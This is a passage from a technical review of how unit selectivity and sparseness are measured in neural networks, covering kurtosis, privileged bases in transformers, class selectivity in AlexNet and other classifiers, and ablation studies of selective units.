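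A small test set can cause the opposite problem by missing rare activations. A unit that is on for 1% of all images has a 37% chance of staying off for an entire sample of 100, in which case its variance is 0 and its kurtosis is undefined. It is equally likely to fire once, which gives an excess kurtosis of 95, and has an 18% chance of firing twice, which gives 45. The sample size also limits the result, because the excess kurtosis of *n* activations can't exceed about *n* − 5. A unit that is on for 0.1% of images has a true excess kurtosis of 995, but a sample of 100 can't give a value above about 95.

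Real neurons show the same effect. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, recorded the responses of 674 cells in two monkeys to 806 photographs of objects, then recomputed kurtosis on random subsets of the data. The average kurtosis grew with subset size. They also tried a contrast index that compares only a cell's strongest and weakest responses. With this many images, it was close to its maximum of 1 for every cell. Kurtosis values from experiments with different numbers of images are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

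### Lifetime and population sparseness

If you write a layer's activations in a table with one column per unit and one row per image, you can apply each of these measures to a column or a row. A column gives lifetime sparseness, which is how rarely one unit responds across many images. A row gives population sparseness, which is how few units respond to one image. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes the Vinje–Gallant index both ways from the firing rates of recorded neurons. In the rest of this report, "selectivity" refers to columns.

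A layer can have lifetime sparseness without population sparseness, or the reverse. Suppose a layer of 100 units is shown 100 images. If each unit is on for a different image, every unit and every image scores as sparse. If all 100 units are on for the same image and off for the other 99, each unit has the same lifetime sparseness as before, but that one image activates the entire layer. If a single unit is on for every image and the other 99 are always off, every image has a sparse response, although no unit distinguishes between any two images.

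Lehky and colleagues credit Willmore and Tolhurst with stressing the distinction in 2001. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several model codes and found that lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. In their own recordings, Lehky and colleagues found a median excess kurtosis of 1.88 for single cells and 9.61 for the population's response to an image, mainly because some cells' firing rates varied more widely than others'. Removing the 10% of cells with the highest lifetime selectivity hardly changed population sparseness, but removing the 10% with the widest range of responses lowered it sharply. When Lehky and colleagues divided each cell's responses by its standard deviation, population sparseness fell below single-cell selectivity.

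*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) reports that the two kinds of sparseness were comparable in a dense sample of cells in monkeys' primary visual cortex. Lehky and colleagues studied a later stage of visual processing, so both results may be right. Neither result justifies inferring one kind of sparseness from the other.

### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

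Kurtosis can also be used to test whether the axes of a network's activation space differ from arbitrary directions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it.

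Layers connect to the residual stream through weight matrices. You could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get a network with the same outputs but completely different numbers in each coordinate. In theory, a single coordinate should therefore be no more meaningful than a random direction. But Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why these outliers line up with the axes. A layer has a privileged basis if its axes are special in this way.

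They reasoned that if features lie in random directions, each feature contributes a little to every coordinate, and its contributions look like random draws from a normal distribution. Sums of normal values are also normal, so the coordinates for one token should have a kurtosis of 3, before subtracting 3. The test computes kurtosis across the coordinates for each token and averages the results over many tokens. This is a population measure, applied to rows of the table.

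In the extreme case where only one of 1,280 coordinates is nonzero, the kurtosis is about 1,278. A random rotation spreads this activation over all the coordinates, with a typical size of 1/36 of the original value in each, and lowers the kurtosis to about 3.

In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 is evidence that the axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features with normally distributed activations would also produce it. A high value also doesn't mean that any coordinate is selective. If one coordinate had the same huge activation for every token, it would raise every token's kurtosis without carrying any information about which token the model is processing.

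"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" investigated why residual stream activations are heavy-tailed along the coordinate axes by training a model with a random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. The model performed essentially as well as the original. Kurtosis in its residual stream was about 3, the value for a Gaussian, but the heavy tails remained in the rotated coordinates where the layers did their computing. Transformers apparently don't need special axes in the residual stream, and the alignment of heavy tails with those axes seems to be a side effect of training.

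After ruling out rounding errors and a normalization step as the main causes, they suspected Adam, a common method for updating weights during training, but didn't test this directly. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reproduced the outliers in a much smaller model, with 12 million parameters. When the same kind of model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't do this rescaling, its residual stream had no privileged basis.

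## What happens when several measures score the same units

One can easily invent units on which the measures disagree. Researchers have scored the same learned units with several measures to find out how much they disagree on those.

### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly and recorded the activations of 233 feature maps in the fifth layer, 2,738 units in the sixth and 2,239 in the seventh. The sixth and seventh layers are fully connected, so each unit receives the entire output of the layer below. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* added signal-detection scores for the same units.

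Many of AlexNet's units look like class detectors by the class selectivity index (SI), but not by precision or top-class selectivity. The average SI was 0.49 in the fifth layer, 0.84 in the sixth and 0.85 in the seventh, where two-thirds of units scored above 0.9. Average precision among the top 100 images was 9.6%, 12.1% and 15.4% in the same layers. Average top-class selectivity, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does, was below 0.25% in all three layers, and none of the units was localist.

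These gaps matter more because the measures also rank the units in different orders. In the 2020 paper, SI and precision had a correlation of 0.38, the highest between any two of the selectivity scores. The correlation between SI and maximum informedness was only 0.14. The table lists the unit with the highest SI and the unit with the highest precision in each layer.

| Unit | Highest in its layer for | SI | Precision (top 100) |
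|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, unit 78 | SI | 0.75 | 5% |
| Layer 5, unit 0 | Precision | 0.55 | 77% |
| Layer 6, unit 582 | SI | 0.93 | 1% |
| Layer 6, unit 1199 | Precision | 0.92 | 95% |
| Layer 7, unit 31 | SI | 0.94 | 11% |
| Layer 7, unit 255 | Precision | 0.90 | 97% |

Unit 582 has an SI of 0.93, so its average activation for its best class is about 28 times its average for all other classes. Yet at most one of the 100 images that activate it most strongly belongs to that class. This can happen because many units stay at zero for most images. A unit can then have a high SI because one class activates it more often than other classes do, even if its few strongest activations, which determine precision, come from other classes.

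Unit 1199 scores well on both measures. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision well above the 75% that earlier work required of an "object detector". But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs among all the images tested. The activations of the other Monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range, and the most common value is zero, which 72 of them have.

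A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also many more images of other things. At the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, the unit's informedness is 0.82, and the paper reports that more than 99% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs. For every unit it reports, at least 96% of the images above the threshold are false alarms.

Percentages like these depend partly on how rare each class is. Only about one image in 580 is a Monarch, so even a unit with a false-alarm rate of 1% responds to more images of other classes than there are Monarch images. Few units could do well by this measure in a dataset with 1,000 classes, and the next layer never has to rely on one unit alone.

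Top-class selectivity is so strict that even an output unit can have a low value. AlexNet's output layer, the eighth, has one unit per class, each trained to respond to that class. The goldfinch unit has a top-class selectivity of 8.4%, about the same as the 8% of the best hidden unit. Its selectivity rises to 95.2% after the softmax, which turns the scores for an image into probabilities. Before the softmax, a few images of other classes can give the goldfinch unit a higher score than most goldfinches do. The softmax compares each goldfinch score with the other classes' scores for the same image, which removes most of these errors.

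A unit with a top-class selectivity of 8% may therefore still be useful for its class. Plotting every image shows how the two units differ. Almost all goldfinches activate the goldfinch unit more than most other images do, while many Monarchs barely activate unit 1199.

Gale and colleagues suggest that the SI's flaws may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found that units with a high SI were not especially important. These flaws can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which doesn't share the main ones. Gale and colleagues also accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One definition they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Unit 1199 doesn't meet it, since the threshold that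 gives 59 hits also gives 1,182 misses.

### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

AlexNet dates from 2012, so Gale and colleagues also looked at two newer image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took units that Network Dissection had already labelled as bus detectors. This method compares the area of a picture where a unit is active with the area people have marked as showing a concept. It divides the overlap by the total area the two cover together, and a unit counts as a detector if the result is at least 0.04.

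The test set was 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 buses in three classes. Each of the 49 units responded to at least 93% of the buses and had a higher average activation for buses than for other images. But the units also responded to between 22% and 97% of the images without a bus label. The highest precision was 58%. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the top-scoring bus unit had an average activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, but none of the 100 images that activated it most was labelled as a bus.

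The labels may exaggerate the problem a little, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a photograph of a traffic light with a bus behind it counts as a false alarm. But this is unlikely to account for a unit that responds to most of the dataset. The required overlap of 0.04 is also lenient, and a unit can meet it while responding to many other things.

### Why some recurrent networks have localist units

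The small recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues built as models of short-term memory do contain localist units. The researchers attribute these units to the need to remember several words at once. If each word is a pattern spread over shared units, two words in memory produce a blend, and a later stage may be unable to tell which two words it contains. Giving each word or letter its own unit avoids this problem, known as the "superposition catastrophe". In support of this explanation, localist units appeared when a network learned to recall lists of words but not when it learned words one at a time.

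AlexNet handles one image at a time, so it has no such pressure to develop localist units. Gale and colleagues say their results fit this explanation, but note that the recurrent networks were very small, which could instead explain the difference. Other researchers had reported highly selective units in networks that generate images, where blending isn't a problem, but nobody had scored those units with the same measures.

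### Face scores, lesions and decoding

Both papers by Gale and colleagues compare scores with each other. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, also compared scores with the damage caused by removing ("lesioning") units. They used a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, which earlier work had shown to contain a set of feature maps whose removal mainly harms face recognition.

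They applied four common measures of face selectivity:

- The face selectivity index has the same form as the SI, with faces as the chosen class. The cut-off of 0.3 means that the response to faces is about twice the response to other images.
- d′ is the difference between the average responses to faces and to other images, divided by their spread. The cut-off was 0.65.
- The Wilcoxon rank-sum test checks whether faces tend to produce higher responses than other images, using only the order of the responses.
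- The t-test compares faces with each of the other categories separately, and a unit has to pass every comparison.

When Lado and Dobs scored each position in a feature map separately, the face selectivity index labelled up to 20% of positions as face-selective, while the other three measures labelled at most 3%. When they scored whole feature maps, d′ labelled the most, up to 35%. They found fewer selective maps when they summarised each map by its average activation than when they used its maximum or the square root of its summed squares.

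They then ranked the maps in the last convolutional layer by each selectivity measure and by the effect of removing them. The face selectivity index came closest to the removal ranking, with a correlation of only −0.29. The minus sign presumably means that the most damaging map had rank 1. The other three measures gave rankings similar to each other but unlike the removal ranking.

For each measure, Lado and Dobs also trained a simple classifier to tell 100 people apart using the activations of 96 maps chosen by that measure. The accuracy was very similar for all four measures. This result and the lesioning result can both be true for several reasons, although they seem to conflict at first.

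Decoding tests whether information is present in a group of maps, while lesioning tests whether the network depends on each map. In the toy network from the first section, unit A responds only to beds but has a weight of zero in the bedroom score. A new classifier could identify bedrooms perfectly from unit A, even though removing that unit changes nothing in the original network. Information about faces can also be spread over many maps, so different sets of 96 maps work about equally well.

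The correlation depends on the order of the maps, but decoding accuracy depends only on which maps are in the group of 96. Two measures that put the same 96 maps in opposite orders would therefore have identical decoding accuracy. The selectivity scores also compare responses to faces with responses to other things, while the decoder has to tell one face from another. A map that responded strongly and equally to every face, and weakly to everything else, would be highly face-selective but would not help the decoder tell faces apart.

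Lado and Dobs don't describe a comparison with 96 randomly chosen maps, so it's unclear whether selecting for faces helped the decoder. Their short conference paper covers one category, and its lesioning results come from a single network.

### Selective units without training

Several simulations show that units in a random network can be selective without training or use. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) simulated cells that excite or inhibit each other through random connections. The cells strongly preferred certain stimuli because strong connections amplified small differences in their input, while inhibition cancelled the part common to all stimuli. The cells providing that input were already selective, but they connected to the network at random.

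Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, modelled an experiment in which mice decide whether a train of pulses is fast or slow. They connected excitatory and inhibitory cells at random and did not train the network. For each cell, they calculated the area under the ROC curve for telling fast from slow trains, and counted the cell as selective if the area fell outside the 95% range for shuffled labels.

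On average, about 36% of the cells were selective, with a range of 14% to 82% across 14 networks. The selectivity was weak but close to that in the mice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the average cell scored 0.08 in the simulation and between 0.1 and 0.16 in the mice. A classifier that read the whole network told fast from slow in 69% to 86% of trials, compared with about 70% to 85% for the mice.

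The simulation shows that these recordings can't rule out a random mouse cortex, though it doesn't show that the cortex is random. In the preprint of the same study, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) also changed the pulse rates from 8 and 16 per second to 10 and 20. On average, 22% of the cells gained or lost selectivity, although the network was the same.

Whether untrained image classifiers have selective units is less settled. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. They counted each position in each feature map of the fifth layer as a separate unit. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces (*p* < 0.001), compared with about 22 expected by chance. These units also responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and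 more to four new sets of faces than to other images.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) disagree in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They required a *t* value above 7 (*p* ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²). All 36 of their trained networks had units that passed and kept their preference on new images. No unit passed in their 20 untrained networks. Some did at a looser threshold of *t* > 3, but their preference didn't reliably carry over to new images.

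Part of the disagreement is about the threshold. With hundreds of images, even a small difference in average response can be statistically significant, and some of the thousands of units in a random network will show such a difference. But the two groups also disagree about whether the preferences in an untrained network hold up on new images, and the threshold can't fully explain that. Whichever group is right, a weak preference for faces is not evidence that a unit has learned anything about faces or that the network uses it.

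### One formula, 120 ways to apply it

Even with a fixed formula, the steps around it can change which units count as selective. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, recorded 692 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice as they explored a ring-shaped platform with two walled sections and two open ones, which mice tend to avoid. For each neuron, Huang and colleagues computed the usual two-condition index, with open and closed sections as the conditions. They then shuffled the data 1,000 times to see what values chance would produce, and labelled the neuron as selective for open sections, for closed sections or for neither.

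They repeated this with 120 combinations of choices that seemed reasonable, many of them common in published work. The choices concerned the following:

- whether the position of the head or the body decides which section the mouse is in
- how to turn the fluorescence signal, an indirect sign of neural firing, into a measure of activity
- whether to average the data over 1 second or keep the original 50 milliseconds
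- whether to use equal amounts of data from both kinds of section
- which of four methods to use for shuffling

For 96.8% of the pairs of combinations, Huang and colleagues couldn't show that more than 90% of neurons got the same label, and for 74.3% they couldn't show that more than 80% did. The measure of activity, the shuffling method and the choice between head and body had large effects, while the width of the time bins had little effect. Leaving out the moments when a mouse was near a boundary barely improved agreement.

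In most cases of poor agreement, the choices had changed both the neuron's index and the spread of values expected by chance. Huang and colleagues recommend one combination, partly because it correctly labeled 33 neurons with a very clear preference or a clear lack of one. That is a reasonable test, but it provides little evidence about neurons with moderate preferences, whose labels are the most likely to change.

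Like neuroscientists who record fluorescence from mice, researchers who study artificial networks have to choose how to process responses. For example, they have to reduce each feature map to one number, and Lado and Dobs found that the method affects how many maps count as selective.

### What to ask about a claim of selectivity

What it means to call a unit selective depends on the measure used. A score based on average activations or on the top few images doesn't show how many members of the class the unit misses or how many other images activate it. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate measure both, and a plot of every activation also shows whether the unit responds to a second class.

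A unit's selectivity score also depends on the test images. Gale and colleagues used only images that AlexNet classified correctly, which probably made the units look more selective than they would on all images. A unit that prefers faces to four kinds of objects may respond just as strongly to something that wasn't tested. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that their comparison of networks with the brain depended strongly on which image set they used to find the selective units.

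Labeling units by a threshold on their score can hide large differences between them. Dipani and Ratan Murty note that "face-selective" can describe both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. The size of the difference in response separates these cases, but a *p* value doesn't, because with enough images both differences will be significant.

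Finally, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. An SI of 0.85, for example, is only average for AlexNet's seventh layer, where the second-best class averages 0.83. Useful baselines include the same measure's scores for other units in the layer, for shuffled labels and for an untrained copy of the network. Scores based on firing rates also depend on whether the researchers subtracted the cell's resting activity.

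## Removing one selective unit from a trained network

To test whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance to the network, Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index (SI).

They used three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. An 11-layer convolutional network learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network learned ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they ablated whole feature maps. After each ablation, they measured how much the loss rose on test images. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class, so it can rise even when the damage is too small to change any of the network's answers.

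### Zero or the average

When Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in their CIFAR-10 networks, fixing the maps at their average activation, computed separately for each position in the map, did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. This is surprising because fixing a unit at its average leaves the typical input to the next layer unchanged.

A likely reason is that many ReLU units are at zero for most images and rarely near their average. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for 10% of images and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1. Fixing it at zero leaves its output unchanged for 90% of images. Fixing it at 1 changes its output for every image, and the average size of the change is 1.8 instead of 1. Fixing more maps at their averages sends the next layer more faint signals unrelated to the image. Morcos and colleagues warn that clamping a unit to a value it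 would rarely take can badly damage a network, and they used zero in all their other experiments.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ablated units in small networks without convolutional layers. In a few cases, replacing a unit's output with its average did slightly less damage than setting it to zero.

### The correlations

Morcos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it. This correlation depends only on how the units rank on each measure. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, so that the most selective unit is also the most damaging to lose, −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

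On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did little harm. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information and found that it was also a poor predictor, although there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

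Morcos and colleagues also compared each unit's selectivity with the L1 norm of its weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. Researchers who prune networks, shrinking them by deleting units, had already found that units with a small L1 norm are usually safe to remove. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should rise with the norm. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

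This is only indirect evidence, because two quantities can each predict a third without being related to each other. Zhou and colleagues made the direct comparison in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Of the properties they tested, only the norm was associated with a larger drop in overall accuracy, while removing more selective units tended to cause a smaller drop.

### How much depth explains

The correlation of −0.428 pools feature maps from all layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and in later layers selectivity is higher and ablating a unit does less damage. The damage may be smaller partly because later layers are wider. The first layer has 64 feature maps and the last has 512, so one map is 1.6% of the first layer but only 0.2% of the last.

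These two trends can produce a negative correlation by themselves. They can even hide a positive one, as in this made-up network with three units in each of two layers:

| Unit | SI | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, unit 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Early layer, unit 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Early layer, unit 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Late layer, unit 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late layer, unit 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Late layer, unit 3 | 0.8 | 3 |

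Within each layer, the more selective unit always matters more, so the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is 1. Across all six units, the correlation is −0.54. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth therefore can't fully explain the correlation, since a correlation caused only by differences between layers would disappear within each layer. But depth probably makes the correlation pooled across layers look worse for selective units than it should. Results from the late layers, where class-selective units are most common, don't support the idea that selectivity does harm.

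Amjad and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, and networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10, making 35 to 50 copies of each. They scored every unit by its mutual information with the class and by a second measure, which is high when the unit's activations for some class differ strongly from its activations overall. Then they ablated units in order of their scores and measured the loss of accuracy.

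When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, they found, much as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing the units with the least information about the class did more harm than removing units at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the relationship reversed, at least in networks with ReLU units, and removing the more informative and selective units did more harm. They used the same scores and ablation method both times, so the change came from separating the layers. They conclude that researchers should not compare such scores across layers, and they cite Simpson's paradox to explain why their result is compatible with the earlier one.

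The feature maps in the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues might not show a positive relationship if treated the same way. Amjad and colleagues removed many units together, which matters if units are redundant, and their networks were small and had no feature maps.

The SI also leaves out the size of a unit's activations. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) separated activation size from selectivity. For each class and each layer of four ImageNet classifiers, they sorted units into 16 groups of equal size by how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how strongly they responded overall. They ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its guesses.

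In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing most other groups had little effect, even when they were just as selective but less active. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship because they averaged over both kinds of selective unit. They also attribute it to pooling layers, since they say early units are typically more active and more selective. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, found that selectivity rises with depth. Both can be true because Hayne and colleagues measure selectivity as the plain difference between average activations, which grows with the size of the activations, while the SI divides that size out.

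Their experiment measures damage to the chosen class only, so it doesn't show whether active, selective units matter more for overall performance. It does make the SI look like an odd choice for predicting the effect of ablation to zero, which removes a unit's whole activation, large or small.

### Object-selective units in the last layers

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that the negative correlations were not weak within a single late layer. If depth were their main source, they should have been. The study used the two fully connected layers before the output, each with 4,096 units, in AlexNet and VGG-19 (a deeper relative of VGG-16), both trained on ImageNet. They deleted a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, which fixes its activation at zero.

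The table gives the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the percentage change in loss when that unit is removed. Kanda and colleagues measured selectivity with their own version of the SI and with the Vinje–Gallant sparseness index, which can be computed without labels.

| Layer | Class selectivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | −0.43 | −0.51 |
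| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected layer | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected layer | −0.10 | −0.13 |

These correlations are each within a single layer, so depth can't explain them. Kanda and colleagues also found negative correlations in nearly all the convolutional layers. Morcos and colleagues saw no relationship in later layers, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that network design or training may explain the difference.

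In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the median effect of deleting a unit was a 0.053% rise in the loss, although according to the paper's title, deleting object-selective units "improves classification performance". Deleting one very selective unit (0.96 on the paper's index) lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective one (0.71) raised it by 0.293%. Only 597 units, about 29% of the more selective half, lowered the loss when deleted. Deleting one of these units raised the loss on images of its own category and lowered it on the rest.

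The choice of test images also limits the claim. For each of the 1,000 categories, Kanda and colleagues kept only the five images, out of 50, that the network recognised best. AlexNet classified 99.4% of these correctly, compared with 56% of the full set, so there were hardly any mistakes left to correct. The fall in loss mostly reflects slightly higher confidence on easy images, and this test doesn't show whether the same units help with difficult ones.

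Rare firing can inflate the selectivity index here too. A unit that fires equally strongly for 50 of the 5,000 images, picked at random, scores at least 0.9, and the median score in both of AlexNet's fully connected layers was about 0.9. Ablating such a unit to zero changes nothing for 99% of the images, because its activation for them is already zero. Units that fire rarely will therefore tend to have high scores, and removing them will tend to do little damage, whether or not they prefer any category. The sparseness column fits this explanation, because sparseness ignores categories but predicted the damage better than the selectivity index in three of the four layers.

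Kanda and colleagues then tested whether the network would perform better without its selective units. They deleted many units from a layer at once, leaving 1,000, and varied the share of the remaining units whose selectivity was below the median. The network did best with a mixture, and worse with only selective or only unselective units. If selective units were useless or harmful, it should have done best with none of them. They got the same result with the sparseness index and with other cut-offs. *Selectivity considered harmful* counts the study as a replication of Morcos and colleagues, which is fair for the correlations but leaves out this experiment.

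### Batch normalization and the claim of harm

Morcos and colleagues called selectivity a poor guide to importance and also suggested that highly class-selective units may harm a network. They based this suggestion partly on their experiments with batch normalization.

Those experiments grew out of the paper's other main result, about networks that memorize. When Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could only memorize them, its accuracy fell faster as they ablated more units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks trained with batch normalization also withstood it better than networks trained without it, and their feature maps had a much lower SI. This suggested that networks that do well on new images depend less on single units,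 partly because their units are less selective.

The memorization experiments don't support the second half of that idea, because they ablated units in random order. They measure how much a network depends on its units in general, and a memorizing network could depend heavily on units that favour no class.

Batch normalization changes much more than selectivity. During training, it normalizes a feature map's values over a batch of images by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. As a result, fewer maps may stay at zero for almost every image. Rare firing inflates the SI, so the index could fall simply because maps fire more often. That would also fit the rise in mutual information that Morcos and colleagues found in the same networks. *Selectivity considered harmful*, which Morcos co-wrote two years later,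 describes changing selectivity through batch normalization as an indirect, correlational approach.

The same paper raises a more basic objection to using ablation to judge whether selective units help or harm a network. Ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. A network that has come to rely on a selective unit will perform worse without it, even if it could have learned the task just as well without ever developing one.

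### Selectivity for classes and for edges

Morcos and Barrett summarised the result for a general audience by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than "confusing" ones. This treats units with a low SI as hard to interpret, but they often aren't. A unit that responds only to vertical edges is easy to describe, but vertical edges appear in pictures of almost everything, so its average activation is similar for every class. The research paper more carefully limits its claim to class selectivity.

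The distinction matters most in early layers, where the negative correlation was strongest and units tend to detect edges and textures. An early unit with a low SI may be selective for something the class labels don't describe.

Ukita (2018) tested one such feature, the orientation of edges, in convolutional networks. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita found that ablating units with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating units with a weak preference, and that networks with more orientation-selective units tended to do better on new images. Amjad and colleagues add that the loss of accuracy was clear in the shallow layers, while ablating units in deeper layers had little overall effect.

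Orientation is a much simpler property than "bed" or "cat", so Ukita's result doesn't show that units for objects also matter. It is also consistent with the correlations that Morcos and colleagues found. In their plots, a unit that responds only to vertical edges would appear unselective, and if ablating it did a lot of damage, that would count as evidence that selective units are less important.

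## Damage to single classes and the removal of groups of units

Most experiments in the previous section judged a unit by the network's overall performance without it, and many removed one unit at a time. Both choices can make a selective unit look unimportant. An average over hundreds of classes changes little when performance drops on only one, and removing a single unit may have little effect if another does the same job.

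### The bed unit's effect on bedrooms

Zhou and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. When they ablated AlexNet's bed unit, overall accuracy on the 365 place classes fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the 0.2 points that the network lost. Even a drop from 100% to 0% on youth hostels would have lowered overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

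Overall accuracy and class accuracy can therefore rank units in opposite orders. Suppose removing a specialist unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and does not affect the others, while removing a generalist unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without the specialist and by 1 point without the generalist, but the largest drop in any one class is 40 times as large without the specialist.

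The bed unit was fairly typical of its layer. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls, when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to waterfalls. In the three layers they plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. They accept that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but argue that any study of a unit's importance should also look at individual classes.

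### How much of the damage is luck

For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the largest drop among 365 classes, each tested on 200 images. The largest of 365 noisy measurements will usually be well above zero, even for a unit unrelated to any class.

A rough calculation shows how large a drop chance alone can produce in the worst-hit class. Suppose that removing a unit makes the network misclassify, on average, 4 images per class that it used to get right and correctly classify 4 that it used to get wrong, with no class affected more than another. The net change for one class has a standard deviation of about 2.8 images, or 1.4 points, and the worst-hit of the 365 classes will seem to lose about 4 points. For the worst loss to reach 10 points by chance, the removal would have to change whether the network is right on nearly a quarter of all images. That is a lot for one feature map out of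 256, so most of the drops above 10 points are probably real, but chance could explain a drop of 3 or 4 points.

The best safeguard against luck would be to find the worst-hit class on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Zhou and colleagues instead compared removing units with removing random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. The worst-class drop for a random direction is also the largest of 365 drops, each measured on 200 images, so luck inflates it too. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, removing a unit hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. The control doesn't measure how large the drop for any particular unit would be on new images, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

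The gains suggest that the changes were not all noise, because noise should make the largest gain in any class about as large as the largest loss, and the gains were slight. The classes that gained also had no obvious connection to the unit, while the most damaged classes in the published examples matched what the unit responds to.

### Which scores predict the damage

Zhou and colleagues compared the damage with four properties of a unit:

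- the L1 norm of its weights
- its class selectivity index (SI)
- its class correlation, which is the highest correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gives to a class
- its concept alignment, which is its best overlap score in Network Dissection

Removing units that scored higher on any of the four measures tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. This relationship was especially strong for the SI and class correlation, and weaker for concept alignment. However, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy.

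They also used a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would harm most. They trained it on the scores of fifth-layer units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two other copies. It was correct for 38.1% of units using their selectivity for each class, 38.3% using their class correlations and 38.7% using their concept alignment. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 512 units, in which case the best and worst results differ by three units.

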